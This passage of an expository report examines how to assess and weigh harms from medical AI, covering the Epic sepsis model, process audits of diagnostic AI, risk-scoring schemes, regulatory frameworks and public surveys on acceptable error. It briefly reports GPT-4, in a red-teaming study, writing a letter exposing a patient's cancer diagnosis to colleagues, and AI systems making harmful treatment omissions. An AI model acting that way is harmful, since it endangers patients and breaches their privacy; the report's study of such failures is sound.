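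Loss of skill takes longer to appear and is harder to study. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may not learn to form their own list of possible diagnoses, but much of the evidence it cites comes from opinion articles and surveys. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported more direct evidence from experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into colonoscopy to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

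If nurses' skills do decline, any plan for them to take over when the software fails gets weaker every year. The map should therefore treat an outage as a separate hazard, with the nurses' current skill as the safeguard.

### The Epic sepsis model in a new setting

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why an assessment of harms should include the setting where a model is used. Epic, whose record system is in more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018 to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, on a measure of ranking where guessing scores 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

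The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and doctors often already knew about the ones it caught. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of these had not received antibiotics in time. It could therefore have added a useful warning to existing care for at most 7% of patients with sepsis, while producing alerts in 6,971 hospital stays.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors would do. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients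 before they received treatment. A step-by-step description of current care might have exposed this problem early by showing when doctors begin to suspect sepsis, since a warning is useful only before then.

Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. An early warning would be especially valuable in those hospitals.

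Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the original in all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

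Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The new version cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded those who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The study did not measure whether the warnings saved lives.

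### The same error in many hospitals

According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, even though the Michigan results had been public since 2021. A known fault can therefore persist for years, although a manufacturer could in principle correct every copy at once.

Identical errors are also harder to notice, because hospitals often discover a problem by comparing themselves with their neighbours. A hospital's results will eventually stand out if its doctors overlook heart attacks in young women and doctors elsewhere don't. But if every hospital uses the same triage model, they may all overlook the same women, and comparing their results won't reveal the error.

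Adjusting a model locally, as in Epic's second version, makes errors less uniform, and buying from different manufacturers can help too. Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's advice, and teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. They infer that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. A regional health authority could therefore reasonably ask some of its hospitals to use a different model, even a slightly less accurate one. A hospital's own map won't reveal this hazard, so someone has to map the whole region.

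### What outcome scores leave out

Most tests of diagnostic AI check whether the final diagnosis is right, but a patient can be harmed before anyone reaches it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. People with clinical training rated a sample of the decisions, and senior physicians settled their larger disagreements. The table covers only cases in which the system reached an acceptable final diagnosis.

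| Source of cases | At least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| Heart patients at an American hospital | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Teaching cases from several specialties | 39.6% | 24.3% |

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol only on the Chinese cases, where it reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6% of the time. In 35.2% of those successful cases, it made a potentially harmful decision along the way. The most common fault across all the systems at the Chinese hospital was again omission, such as failing to start an urgent treatment. The higher American figure may partly reflect weaker models, because data rules did not allow GPT-5.6 Sol to be used on those records.

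The rate of potential harm is higher per patient than per decision because each patient goes through several decisions. The Chinese cases had about four decisions before the final one. If each of those four carried an independent 20% chance of potential harm, 59% of patients would face at least one potentially harmful decision (1 − 0.8⁴). The ratings are also uncertain, because ten raters who judged the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more than chance would predict about which carried moderate or severe potential harm. The audit shows hazards in the AI's decisions but not whether the AI is more dangerous than the hospitals' own doctors, because Chen and colleagues did not rate the doctors' decisions.

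The audit also tested what happens after someone catches an error. The system corrected 24.8% of its errors when told only to reconsider, and 73.6% when given an explanation of the problem and the right action. But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision soon followed in 30.2% of the explained cases, compared with 19.7% of the others. A nurse pressing "reject" is therefore a weak safeguard, and even a good correction needs a follow-up check.

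Some harms have nothing to do with accuracy. One participant in the red-teaming study asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, and the model wrote it. Even if every medical fact in the letter were correct, it would still reveal his diagnosis to his colleagues before he knew. A team is more likely to find this kind of harm by asking who will read each output than by scoring the text.

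Measuring what happens to patients is better than scoring answers, but ordinary trials are too small to detect rare harms. In a later trial at Penda's clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and independent reviewers found no sign that the AI had caused serious harm. But there were only 33 deaths and hospital admissions among the 9,691 patients. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in such rare events, so a clinic that wants to know about these harms beforehand has to trace how they could happen.

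## Weighing harms and sorting uses by risk

A risk map of the chest-pain line would include both deaths after false all-clears and needless trips to hospital. A hospital has to weigh these very different harms against each other to decide which to reduce first, or whether to use the tool at all.

### Six dimensions of a harm

The table describes two harms from the imaginary chest-pain tool, using the earlier figures and assuming it acts alone on 100,000 calls a year.

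| | Death after a false all-clear | Needless hospital trip |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per call | 0.012% | 28.5% |
| Severity | Death | A lost day, worry, perhaps unnecessary tests |
| Reversibility | None | Usually complete within days |
| Number affected per year | 12 | 28,500 |
| Distribution | Perhaps more often people with unusual symptoms | Well callers, and ill patients who wait behind them |
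| Confidence in the estimate | Low, because such deaths are rare and hard to trace | High, because the hospital sees every case |

Probability is often the hardest of these to estimate before anyone has used the software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, notes in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that experts have no agreed method for estimating how likely software is to fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest of the chain. On the chest-pain line, this means assuming a false all-clear, which gives a 2% chance of a preventable death for someone having a heart attack. This is a sensible way to sort uses before anyone knows how accurate a tool is, but it can't help a hospital choose between two tools, because one that misses 5 heart attacks in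 100 gets the same estimate as one that misses 12.

Reversibility applies to decisions as well as injuries. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, sorts tasks into three tiers by the consequences of an error, the reversibility of the decision and the amount of human judgement involved. The same output can therefore be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Doctors can usually correct a wrong suggestion about fluids within hours, but not one that leads them to withdraw life support. A hospital that scores reversibility separately should avoid counting it twice, since permanent injuries already score high for severity.

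The number of people harmed at once can matter even when the yearly average is the same. Suppose one tool causes 12 deaths every year, while another causes none for nine years and then 120 in the tenth, after a faulty update. The sudden failure is easier to notice, but it could also frighten people out of calling the line, and some of them would then die at home. Twelve deaths spread evenly among callers are also easier to justify than twelve concentrated in a group that already gets worse care.

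When confidence in an estimate of harm is low, the true harm could be much greater. If a hospital tries the tool on 1,000 calls and nobody dies, a standard statistical rule of thumb says the true death rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That would be 300 deaths per 100,000 calls, or 25 times the figure in the table.

### When the score ranks a needless trip above a death

Many hospitals rate the probability and severity of each harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. They might give a death 5 for severity and 1 for probability, for a score of 5. A needless trip might get 2 for severity and 5 for probability, for a score of 10. The hospital would then put more effort into preventing needless trips than preventing deaths.

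The scale is partly at fault because it treats a death as only two and a half times as bad as a needless trip. The scores can also change when a team divides the same harms into different entries. If it splits the needless trips into ten entries, one for each symptom the tool misjudged, each entry has a lower probability. With a probability score of 2 instead of 5, each would score 4 and rank below the deaths, although just as many people would make a needless trip.

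A better scale reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the hospital counts a death as 1,000 times as bad as a needless trip. The 12 deaths then amount to 12,000 units of harm and the 28,500 trips to 28,500 units, so the trips still count as worse overall. The deaths outweigh the trips only if one death is more than 2,375 times as bad as one trip (28,500/12). The earlier values of £2 million for preventing a death and £800 for a needless trip give a ratio of 2,500, so the deaths count as slightly worse. At £850 per trip, the order would reverse.

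### Whether small harms can add up to a death

Some philosophers would accept that enough needless trips are worse than a death. Alastair Norcross points out that societies already accept extra deaths for many small conveniences, for instance by setting speed limits higher than necessary. He also argues that one death seems less bad than a larger number of people suffering something slightly less terrible than death, which in turn seems less bad than a still larger number suffering something slightly milder. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that enough headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who accepts every step but rejects the conclusion has to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

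T. M. Scanlon's best-known example supports the opposite conclusion. A technician is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him immediately, however many viewers there are, because each viewer loses only a little and nobody experiences the combined loss. On this view, the losses of 28,500 callers who each lose a day cannot be added together to outweigh one person's death.

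The partially aggregative view, mentioned earlier in connection with the gastric cancer patients and the broken ankles, lies between these positions. Alex Voorhoeve defends a version in which smaller harms count against a graver one only if they are serious enough relative to it. A wasted day would not count against a death, but losing a limb might. It is hard to say where the threshold should be, and a small change in it can reverse a decision that affects thousands of people.

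Before setting minor harms aside, a hospital should check whether they lead to serious ones. If 1 in 5,000 needless trips ended in a fatal complication from an unnecessary test, the trips would cause about 6 deaths a year, half as many as the false all-clears cause. Someone who refuses to weigh lost days against lives would still have to count these deaths.

Few people could follow a rule that no number of needless trips ever outweighs a death, because the hospital would have to tell every caller to come in. People accept tiny risks of death for small benefits whenever they drive to a shop, so a caller with no special reason to expect a heart attack might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to avoid a 28.5% chance of a wasted day. A reasonable compromise is to report deaths and lasting injuries separately from minor harms, set a limit on these serious harms, and state how many minor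 harms the hospital would accept to prevent one more serious one. Combining all harms into a single total would hide the number of serious harms, the limit, and the trade-off.

### From technical assessment to standard, innovative or experimental use

Allen and colleagues propose an algorithm, or procedure, for getting from possible harms to a decision, and try it on Consent-GPT, their hypothetical chatbot that explains surgery. The hospital begins with a technical assessment of whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system. The evidence can come from outside medicine, and the hospital need not yet show that the system is safe in practice. For Consent-GPT, Allen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which language models gave clinical information about as well as physicians did. If a system has little or no scientific support, the hospital goes no further until new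 evidence appears.

The hospital next asks what could go wrong when staff start using the system, such as old computers that can't run it, biased training data or unclear legal responsibility. Such problems call for a remedy but do not rule the system out. The hospital must also check that the system meets the rules for medical devices.

The hospital evaluates harms and benefits only after that. Allen and colleagues propose that it estimate the severity of each outcome by asking how a reasonable person would see it, then adjust the estimates after discussions with patients. The result places the system in one of three categories.

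| | Standard use | Innovative use | Experimental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with current practice | No added risk | Moderate departure | Large departure |
| Research ethics approval | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Human oversight of outputs | Minimal | Regular | Regular |
| Evidence to collect | Monitoring in use | A comparative study, such as a randomised trial | Early studies of safety and usefulness |
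| One of their examples | Writing discharge summaries | Judging urgency in an emergency department | Choosing embryos for fertility treatment |

If the risks outweigh the benefits, the hospital rejects the system. If it is unclear whether they do, the hospital consults a wide range of experts. It may go ahead if they reasonably disagree, but not if they agree that the system is a bad idea. This rule is lenient toward new technology, though ethics approval and human oversight limit the danger. Finally, the hospital checks whether the system is worth its cost, and it offers patients a choice if they will deal with the system directly. Consent-GPT is classified as an innovative use, so surgeons would at first review every patient's consent.

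The category definitions can conflict. With 12 preventable deaths instead of the nurses' 20, the chest-pain tool adds no risk overall, which suggests standard use. But removing the nurse from the call is a large departure from current practice, which suggests experimental use. The best way to resolve the conflict is probably to consider how confident the hospital is in the estimate of 12 deaths. Until a good trial confirms it, the hospital should treat the tool as experimental. Allen and colleagues expect a system's category to change as evidence accumulates.

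### A flaw in the formula

Allen and colleagues calculate risk and expected benefit in the same way:

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

expected benefit = probability of benefit × size of benefit × uncertainty

They define uncertainty as 1/confidence, where confidence lies between 0 and 1. If the hospital is only half confident in an estimate of harm, uncertainty is 2 and the risk doubles. This is cautious for harms, but the same rule is incautious for benefits because it doubles a benefit when the evidence for it is weak.

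Suppose a tool has a 1% chance of causing a harm of size 50 and a 10% chance of producing a benefit of size 10. The hospital has good evidence about the harm (confidence 0.8) and poor evidence about the benefit (confidence 0.25).

| | Ignoring uncertainty | Formula as printed | Benefit multiplied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Expected benefit | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Benefit divided by risk | 2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

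The printed formula divides benefits by confidence, so a manufacturer could make its tool look better by running a worse study of its benefits. When confidence is the same for harms and benefits, the uncertainty terms cancel out of the comparison. Multiplying benefits by confidence instead removes the advantage of a worse study and reverses the verdict here.

The corrected version may be too strict, however. If confidence is 0.5 on both sides, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm for the tool to pass. That would block many new tools, including some that replace practices nobody has studied properly either. It would be better to calculate the result with the best estimates, then repeat it with pessimistic ones. If the two results disagree and a trial could remove the uncertainty, running the trial would be better than rejecting the tool.

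The flaw probably did not affect the verdict on Consent-GPT, because Allen and colleagues reached it by describing the harms and benefits in words, without putting numbers into the formula. They also deliberately give no numerical cut-offs between the categories, to keep the procedure flexible enough for different settings. Cut-offs would mean little until hospitals agreed on a scale for severity, since a hospital that scores death as 100 will get different totals from one that scores it as 1,000. But this flexibility means that two hospitals could put the same tool in different categories, and only one of them would then need ethics approval.

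### The FDA's two axes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has suggested a simpler way to sort uses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The paper covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. It is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for manufacturers and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only several years later.

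The framework's two axes are what the software does and how bad the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The four uses below are FDA examples, but their positions on the consequences axis are approximate.

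| Use | What the software does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke | Informs without directing | Moderate |
| Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs an action | Severe |
| Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Fairly limited |
| Starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

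The stroke software and the strep software both act alone, but a mistake with clot-dissolving drugs can kill, so the stroke software is clearly riskier. Comparing the strep software with the chest-pain adviser is harder, because the strep software has more independence but the adviser's mistakes are more dangerous. A grid can rank such pairs only if someone decides how much extra independence is as worrying as a given increase in severity.

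The FDA would judge an output by what it does, regardless of its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A conversation can drift from general information to instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. It may treat a use as more serious if patients, or other users who can't check the output, rely on it. It would count sending too many people for care as a harm, as well as sending too few. This would correct a weakness in symptom-checker safety scores that ignore needless hospital trips.

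*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, since more independent software gets less oversight and its errors are more likely to cause harm. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the activity axis leaves out how often the software is wrong. Suppose one tool acts alone and is wrong in 1 case in 100. Another is wrong in 10 cases in 100, and a nurse catches 8 of those errors. The supervised tool ranks lower on the activity axis, but it still leaves 2 uncaught errors in every 100 cases, twice as many as the tool that acts alone.

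Covington notes that the framework also leaves open whether a function counts as a medical device at all, what evidence the FDA would want for each part of the grid, and how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The grid does not account for the number of people affected, the distribution of harm between groups, or confidence in the estimates. A tool that advises 50 patients a year could therefore be in the same position on the grid as one that advises 5 million.

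### International categories and four tiers

An older scheme that looks similar, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), sorts software into four categories, with category IV having the greatest potential impact on patients or public health. IMDRF meant it as a common reference for regulators, and it does not replace their own legal classes.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
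|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A possible heart attack is a critical condition, so the chest-pain tool would probably be in category II if it only showed the nurse background information that prompted no immediate action, category III if it sorted callers by urgency for her, and category IV if it diagnosed them itself. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical when ordinary people use the software without professional support, which often moves the software up a category.

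The IMDRF categories are the same for software that acts alone and software whose diagnosis a doctor checks. Software that reads brain scans to guide urgent stroke treatment is in category IV either way, but the FDA would place the two versions differently. IMDRF's 2025 guidance describes several degrees of autonomy but adds no new categories.

The two schemes can also rate severity differently. IMDRF puts a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out their mealtime insulin in category II, reasoning that the treatment is not normally needed urgently to prevent death or lasting harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting kind, high on its grid. The tasks differ, but both could lead a patient to take a dangerous dose.

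In a comment article in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals sort uses of language models into four tiers based on potential harm. Low-risk uses, such as scheduling and general patient education, need local rules and human sign-off before anything reaches the public. Moderate-risk uses, such as summarising records, need a clinician to confirm each output. High-risk uses, such as recommending treatments, need formal clinical validation and approval by a multidisciplinary group. Hospitals should not routinely allow critical uses, such as prescribing and diagnosing without a clinician, unless they have regulatory approval, safety trials and a way for people to intervene immediately.

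The next table shows how all four schemes classify three uses. Some placements are the schemes' own examples, and the others follow from the schemes' definitions.

| | Writing discharge summaries | Judging how urgently a patient needs care | Prescribing alone for strep throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Standard (lowest of three) | Innovative (middle) | No example given |
| FDA | May not be a device | Directs an action, severe consequences | Acts alone, fairly limited consequences |
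| IMDRF | I or II, if it is a device | III | II or III |
| Mohammad and colleagues | High (third of four) | High | Critical (highest) |

The sharpest disagreement is over discharge summaries. Allen and colleagues would let a hospital start using software to draft them without ethics approval and with minimal human oversight, while Mohammad and colleagues would require clinical validation first. Both positions have merit, because most errors in these summaries do little damage, but leaving out a blood-thinning drug can lead to a stroke weeks later. A hospital could reasonably let the software draft routine summaries with light checks and require a doctor to compare the drug list with the chart for the rest.

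The two approaches also differ over strep throat because Mohammad and colleagues put all prescribing without a clinician in the top tier, whatever the drug. The FDA's approach seems better here. A wrong antibiotic for a sore throat can cause an allergic reaction, but it is much less dangerous on average than a wrong clot-dissolving drug, so the hospital should save its most demanding checks for clot-dissolving drugs. However, a rule based on autonomy alone is easier to enforce because nobody has to argue about which drugs are safe enough.

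### Whether the categories consider the care being replaced

Allen and colleagues come closest to including the comparator, because they define standard use as use that adds no risk beyond what current practice accepts. They admit that hospitals may have little data on how well people perform the task, and suggest using a clinician's performance as a stand-in.

The other schemes' risk categories mostly don't depend on the comparator. IMDRF's 2014 document lists the benefit of the software's information "vs. baseline" among the factors that affect patient safety, but the category depends only on the patient's condition and the role of the information. In its 2025 guidance, IMDRF asks whether software will replace or add to an existing process, and whether it provides a service that would otherwise be unavailable. IMDRF says regulators should weigh benefits too, but separately from the risk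 category. The FDA's grid includes the consequences of a wrong output but not what would have happened to the patient otherwise. Innolitics reports that the FDA does suggest using a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician as the comparator when testing open-ended outputs. Mohammad and colleagues also base their tiers on potential harm, without adjusting for the care a patient would otherwise get.

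There is a good reason to leave existing care out when assigning a risk category. The category mainly determines how much evidence a tool needs, including evidence of how it compares with existing care. If a manufacturer could get a lower category by asserting that existing care is poor, it could avoid the study that would test the assertion. The category therefore indicates how much scrutiny a tool needs, but a hospital cannot use it to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

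The right amount of scrutiny can also depend on the care a tool replaces, because patients continue to rely on that care while evidence is gathered. Suppose the chest-pain tool will cause either 12 preventable deaths a year, as expected, or 50 if it is much worse, and a trial to find out would take a year. In a region with no phone line, where 40 people a year die preventably, using the tool immediately saves lives on average if the chance that it works as expected is above about 26%. Where nurses already answer the calls and 20 people a year die preventably, that chance has to be above about 79%. The FDA and IMDRF schemes would classify the tool the same way in both regions.

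## Who sets the level of acceptable risk

At least seven groups have a reasonable claim to decide whether the chest-pain tool's 12 preventable deaths a year are acceptable, and each tends to overlook something.

| Group | Claim to decide | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | They suffer the harm | Other patients who need the same beds and ambulances |
| The public | It pays, and anyone may need care | What a lower miss rate costs |
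| Clinicians | They know the disease and see what errors do | Mistakes they share with colleagues |
| Hospitals | They know their own callers, staff and budget | Deaths at home that never reach their records |
| Developers | They know what the model can do | Costs that fall on hospitals and patients |
| Regulators | They can compare products and bind everyone | People who die while a good tool awaits approval |
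| Courts | They hear from the people an error injured | People whom the same policy saved |

Developers currently have the most influence. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI, and that often nobody knows how much weight they gave to users' preferences. Developers have a weak claim to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because they profit from sales and rarely suffer the harm. But only they can say which combinations of sensitivity and specificity a model can reach, and the other groups need that information to choose sensibly.

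Patients have the strongest claim to set the level of acceptable risk, but their interests differ. Someone who knows she is having a heart attack wants a phone triage tool to miss nobody, even if she would have accepted a small risk beforehand. Courts hear only from callers like her whom the tool wrongly cleared, because they have no reason to hear from those it saved.

### What Swedish doctors and the public demanded

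In 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues asked doctors and the public how accurate medical AI must be. They mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults across Sweden, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: triage of chest pain, triage of sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, it gave the accuracy of current human practice and asked for the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

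| Chest-pain triage | Nurse | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 well callers | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded better-than-human accuracy in the other two tasks. At these response rates, roughly 225 physicians and 155 members of the public replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so.

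The public's answer probably doesn't reflect careful thought about how much risk is acceptable. Respondents compared each type of error with a fixed human figure, so they could demand fewer of both without giving anything up. Their answers therefore don't show how many needless referrals they consider as bad as one missed emergency. Taken literally, the physicians' minimum would rule out an AI that referred 94 of 100 emergencies and only 10 of 100 well callers. Hardly anyone who understood that choice would keep the nurse, who misses 16 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 66 of 100 well callers.

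The public accepted 50 needless referrals but no misses, which suggests that people know the errors differ in importance. The physicians accepted 5 misses, perhaps because they know that no test is perfect. But an AI could miss nobody simply by classifying everyone as sick, as Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner who worked on the study, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

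It would be better to ask people to choose between options, such as keeping a nurse who misses 16 emergencies or using an AI that misses 8. Someone who wrote "zero" on the questionnaire might well choose the AI. Researchers could then vary the number of needless referrals until people changed their minds. This would show how many needless referrals people would accept to avoid one missed emergency, which is the figure needed for the earlier triage calculation.

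Existing tools are far from the public's standard. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested a model on 5,031 patients. At a setting that caught 97.6% of heart attacks, the model ruled out only 14% of patients, and 23 of the 706 people it ruled out were having a heart attack. These figures imply a specificity of about 17%, even though the model had an ECG to read, which a phone line would not have. A review of AI triage in primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found that tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. The studies used different definitions, and none reported serious harm caused by the AI.

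### Tolerances that include a trade-off

Researchers in telephone triage have proposed limits on both missed diagnoses and needless referrals. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* cites earlier work that accepts a missed diagnosis rate of at most 1%, and at most 25 to 50 needless referrals for each patient with a heart attack or a closely related condition. The work assumes that 5% of callers have such a condition. The study translates these limits into two requirements: at least 99% of the callers whom the service clears must be free of these conditions, and specificity must be at least 50%.

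The 1% limit is looser than the Swedish physicians' 5 misses in 100, although it sounds stricter. Among 1,000 callers, 50 are ill and 950 are well. If the service clears half of the well callers, it can also clear nearly 5 of the ill ones and still meet the 99% requirement, with a sensitivity of only about 90%. People who debate tolerances therefore need to say whether a percentage refers to all ill callers or to all cleared callers.

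The limit on needless referrals is also odd, because there are only 19 well callers for each ill one, so even a service that referred everybody would stay below 25 per case. The figure makes more sense if it means that finding one more ill caller is worth 25 to 50 needless referrals. That would imply referring anyone whose risk is above roughly 2% to 4%.

Neither of the two scores in the study met the standard, nor did the Dutch triage protocol in an earlier study, so a regulator should not apply the standard only to AI.

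Clinicians in other fields also tend to ask more of AI than of people. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll at a Danish radiology department in 2022. On average, the 44 staff would accept errors in 11.3% of knee arthritis reports by humans, but in only 6.8% of those by AI. The researchers excluded one outlier, who would have allowed AI an error rate of 80%. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Unlike the Swedish public, these staff accepted some errors from AI, possibly because misreading an arthritic knee is rarely fatal.

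In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. That dermatologist, like the cardiologist in the chest-pain example, can't see every patient.

Clinicians may also be poor judges of whether a tool meets their standard. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that many people judged an AI's credibility by how often it agreed with clinicians. A tool judged this way loses credibility each time it correctly contradicts a doctor. Some people in these studies wanted AI to work "flawlessly", while researchers were suspicious of very high accuracy, and one said a really good result filled them "with doom".

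### Accuracy, explanation or a responsible doctor

People's priorities also depend on which options a survey offers. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reported a choice experiment with 1,027 Danish adults. Each person picked a favourite, or none, from each of 12 sets of three imaginary AI systems. The systems differed in features such as accuracy and who was responsible for the decision, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

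| Change in the AI system | Gain in estimated preference score |
|---|---|
| A physician is responsible for the decision, not the system | 3.80 |
| As explainable as a physician's decision, instead of no explanation | 1.94 |
| Tested for biased decisions, instead of untested | 1.20 |
| Significantly better than a physician, instead of equally good | 0.59 |

In Ploug and colleagues' survey, accuracy accounted for only 6.6% of the total weight in respondents' choices, compared with 46.8% for responsibility and 27.3% for explanation. On these figures, the average respondent would give up a significantly better system to keep a physician responsible. But every system in the survey was at least as good as a physician, and the researchers acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have made accuracy matter more.

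*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, a German experiment by Kühne and Jacobsen, analysed answers collected from 3,030 people between December 2023 and February 2024. Each person rated imaginary hospital systems on a seven-point scale. For diagnosis, support was 0.78 points lower if the AI made more mistakes than doctors, and 0.70 points higher if it made fewer. Support fell by 0.86 points if doctors couldn't trace the AI's decisions and nobody monitored it. Letting the AI decide alone lowered support by only 0.41 points.

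The missing option explains only part of the difference between the two surveys. Even without the less accurate systems, the Germans gave more weight to an improvement in accuracy (0.70) than to doctors making the decision (0.41). The Danish question was also about who was responsible, while the German one was about who made the decision and told the patient. Someone might accept software making the decision but still want a doctor to be responsible for the result.

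Halving the cost of diagnosis had no clear effect on support among survey respondents in Germany, which counts somewhat against the argument by Mainz and colleagues that savings can justify a less accurate system. But that argument depends on the hospital spending the savings on other patients, and respondents were not told how the money would be used.

Americans in a later survey were more wary of AI. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 people in November 2025 whose diagnosis they would trust most in a complex case. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who then checked the diagnosis with AI, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then checked. The respondents came from a commercial panel and nearly two-thirds were men, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.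 The question also measured trust without giving accuracy figures, and a person who trusts doctors more might still choose the AI after learning that it misses half as many cancers.

Ploug and colleagues give two reasons for taking such preferences into account: respect for people's ability to protect their own interests, and the democratic principle that policy should represent the public. They add that preferences alone cannot settle policy, which seems right, particularly when survey answers change with the wording of the questions. Surveys are a better guide to which harms and safeguards people care about than to the exact miss rate a regulator should allow.

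### Risk-weighted expected utility

Two patients can agree on all the facts, and on how bad each outcome would be, and still want different decisions. The standard theory of rational choice multiplies the value, or utility, of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For a choice with two possible outcomes, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is:

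REU = u(low) + r(p)[u(high) − u(low)]

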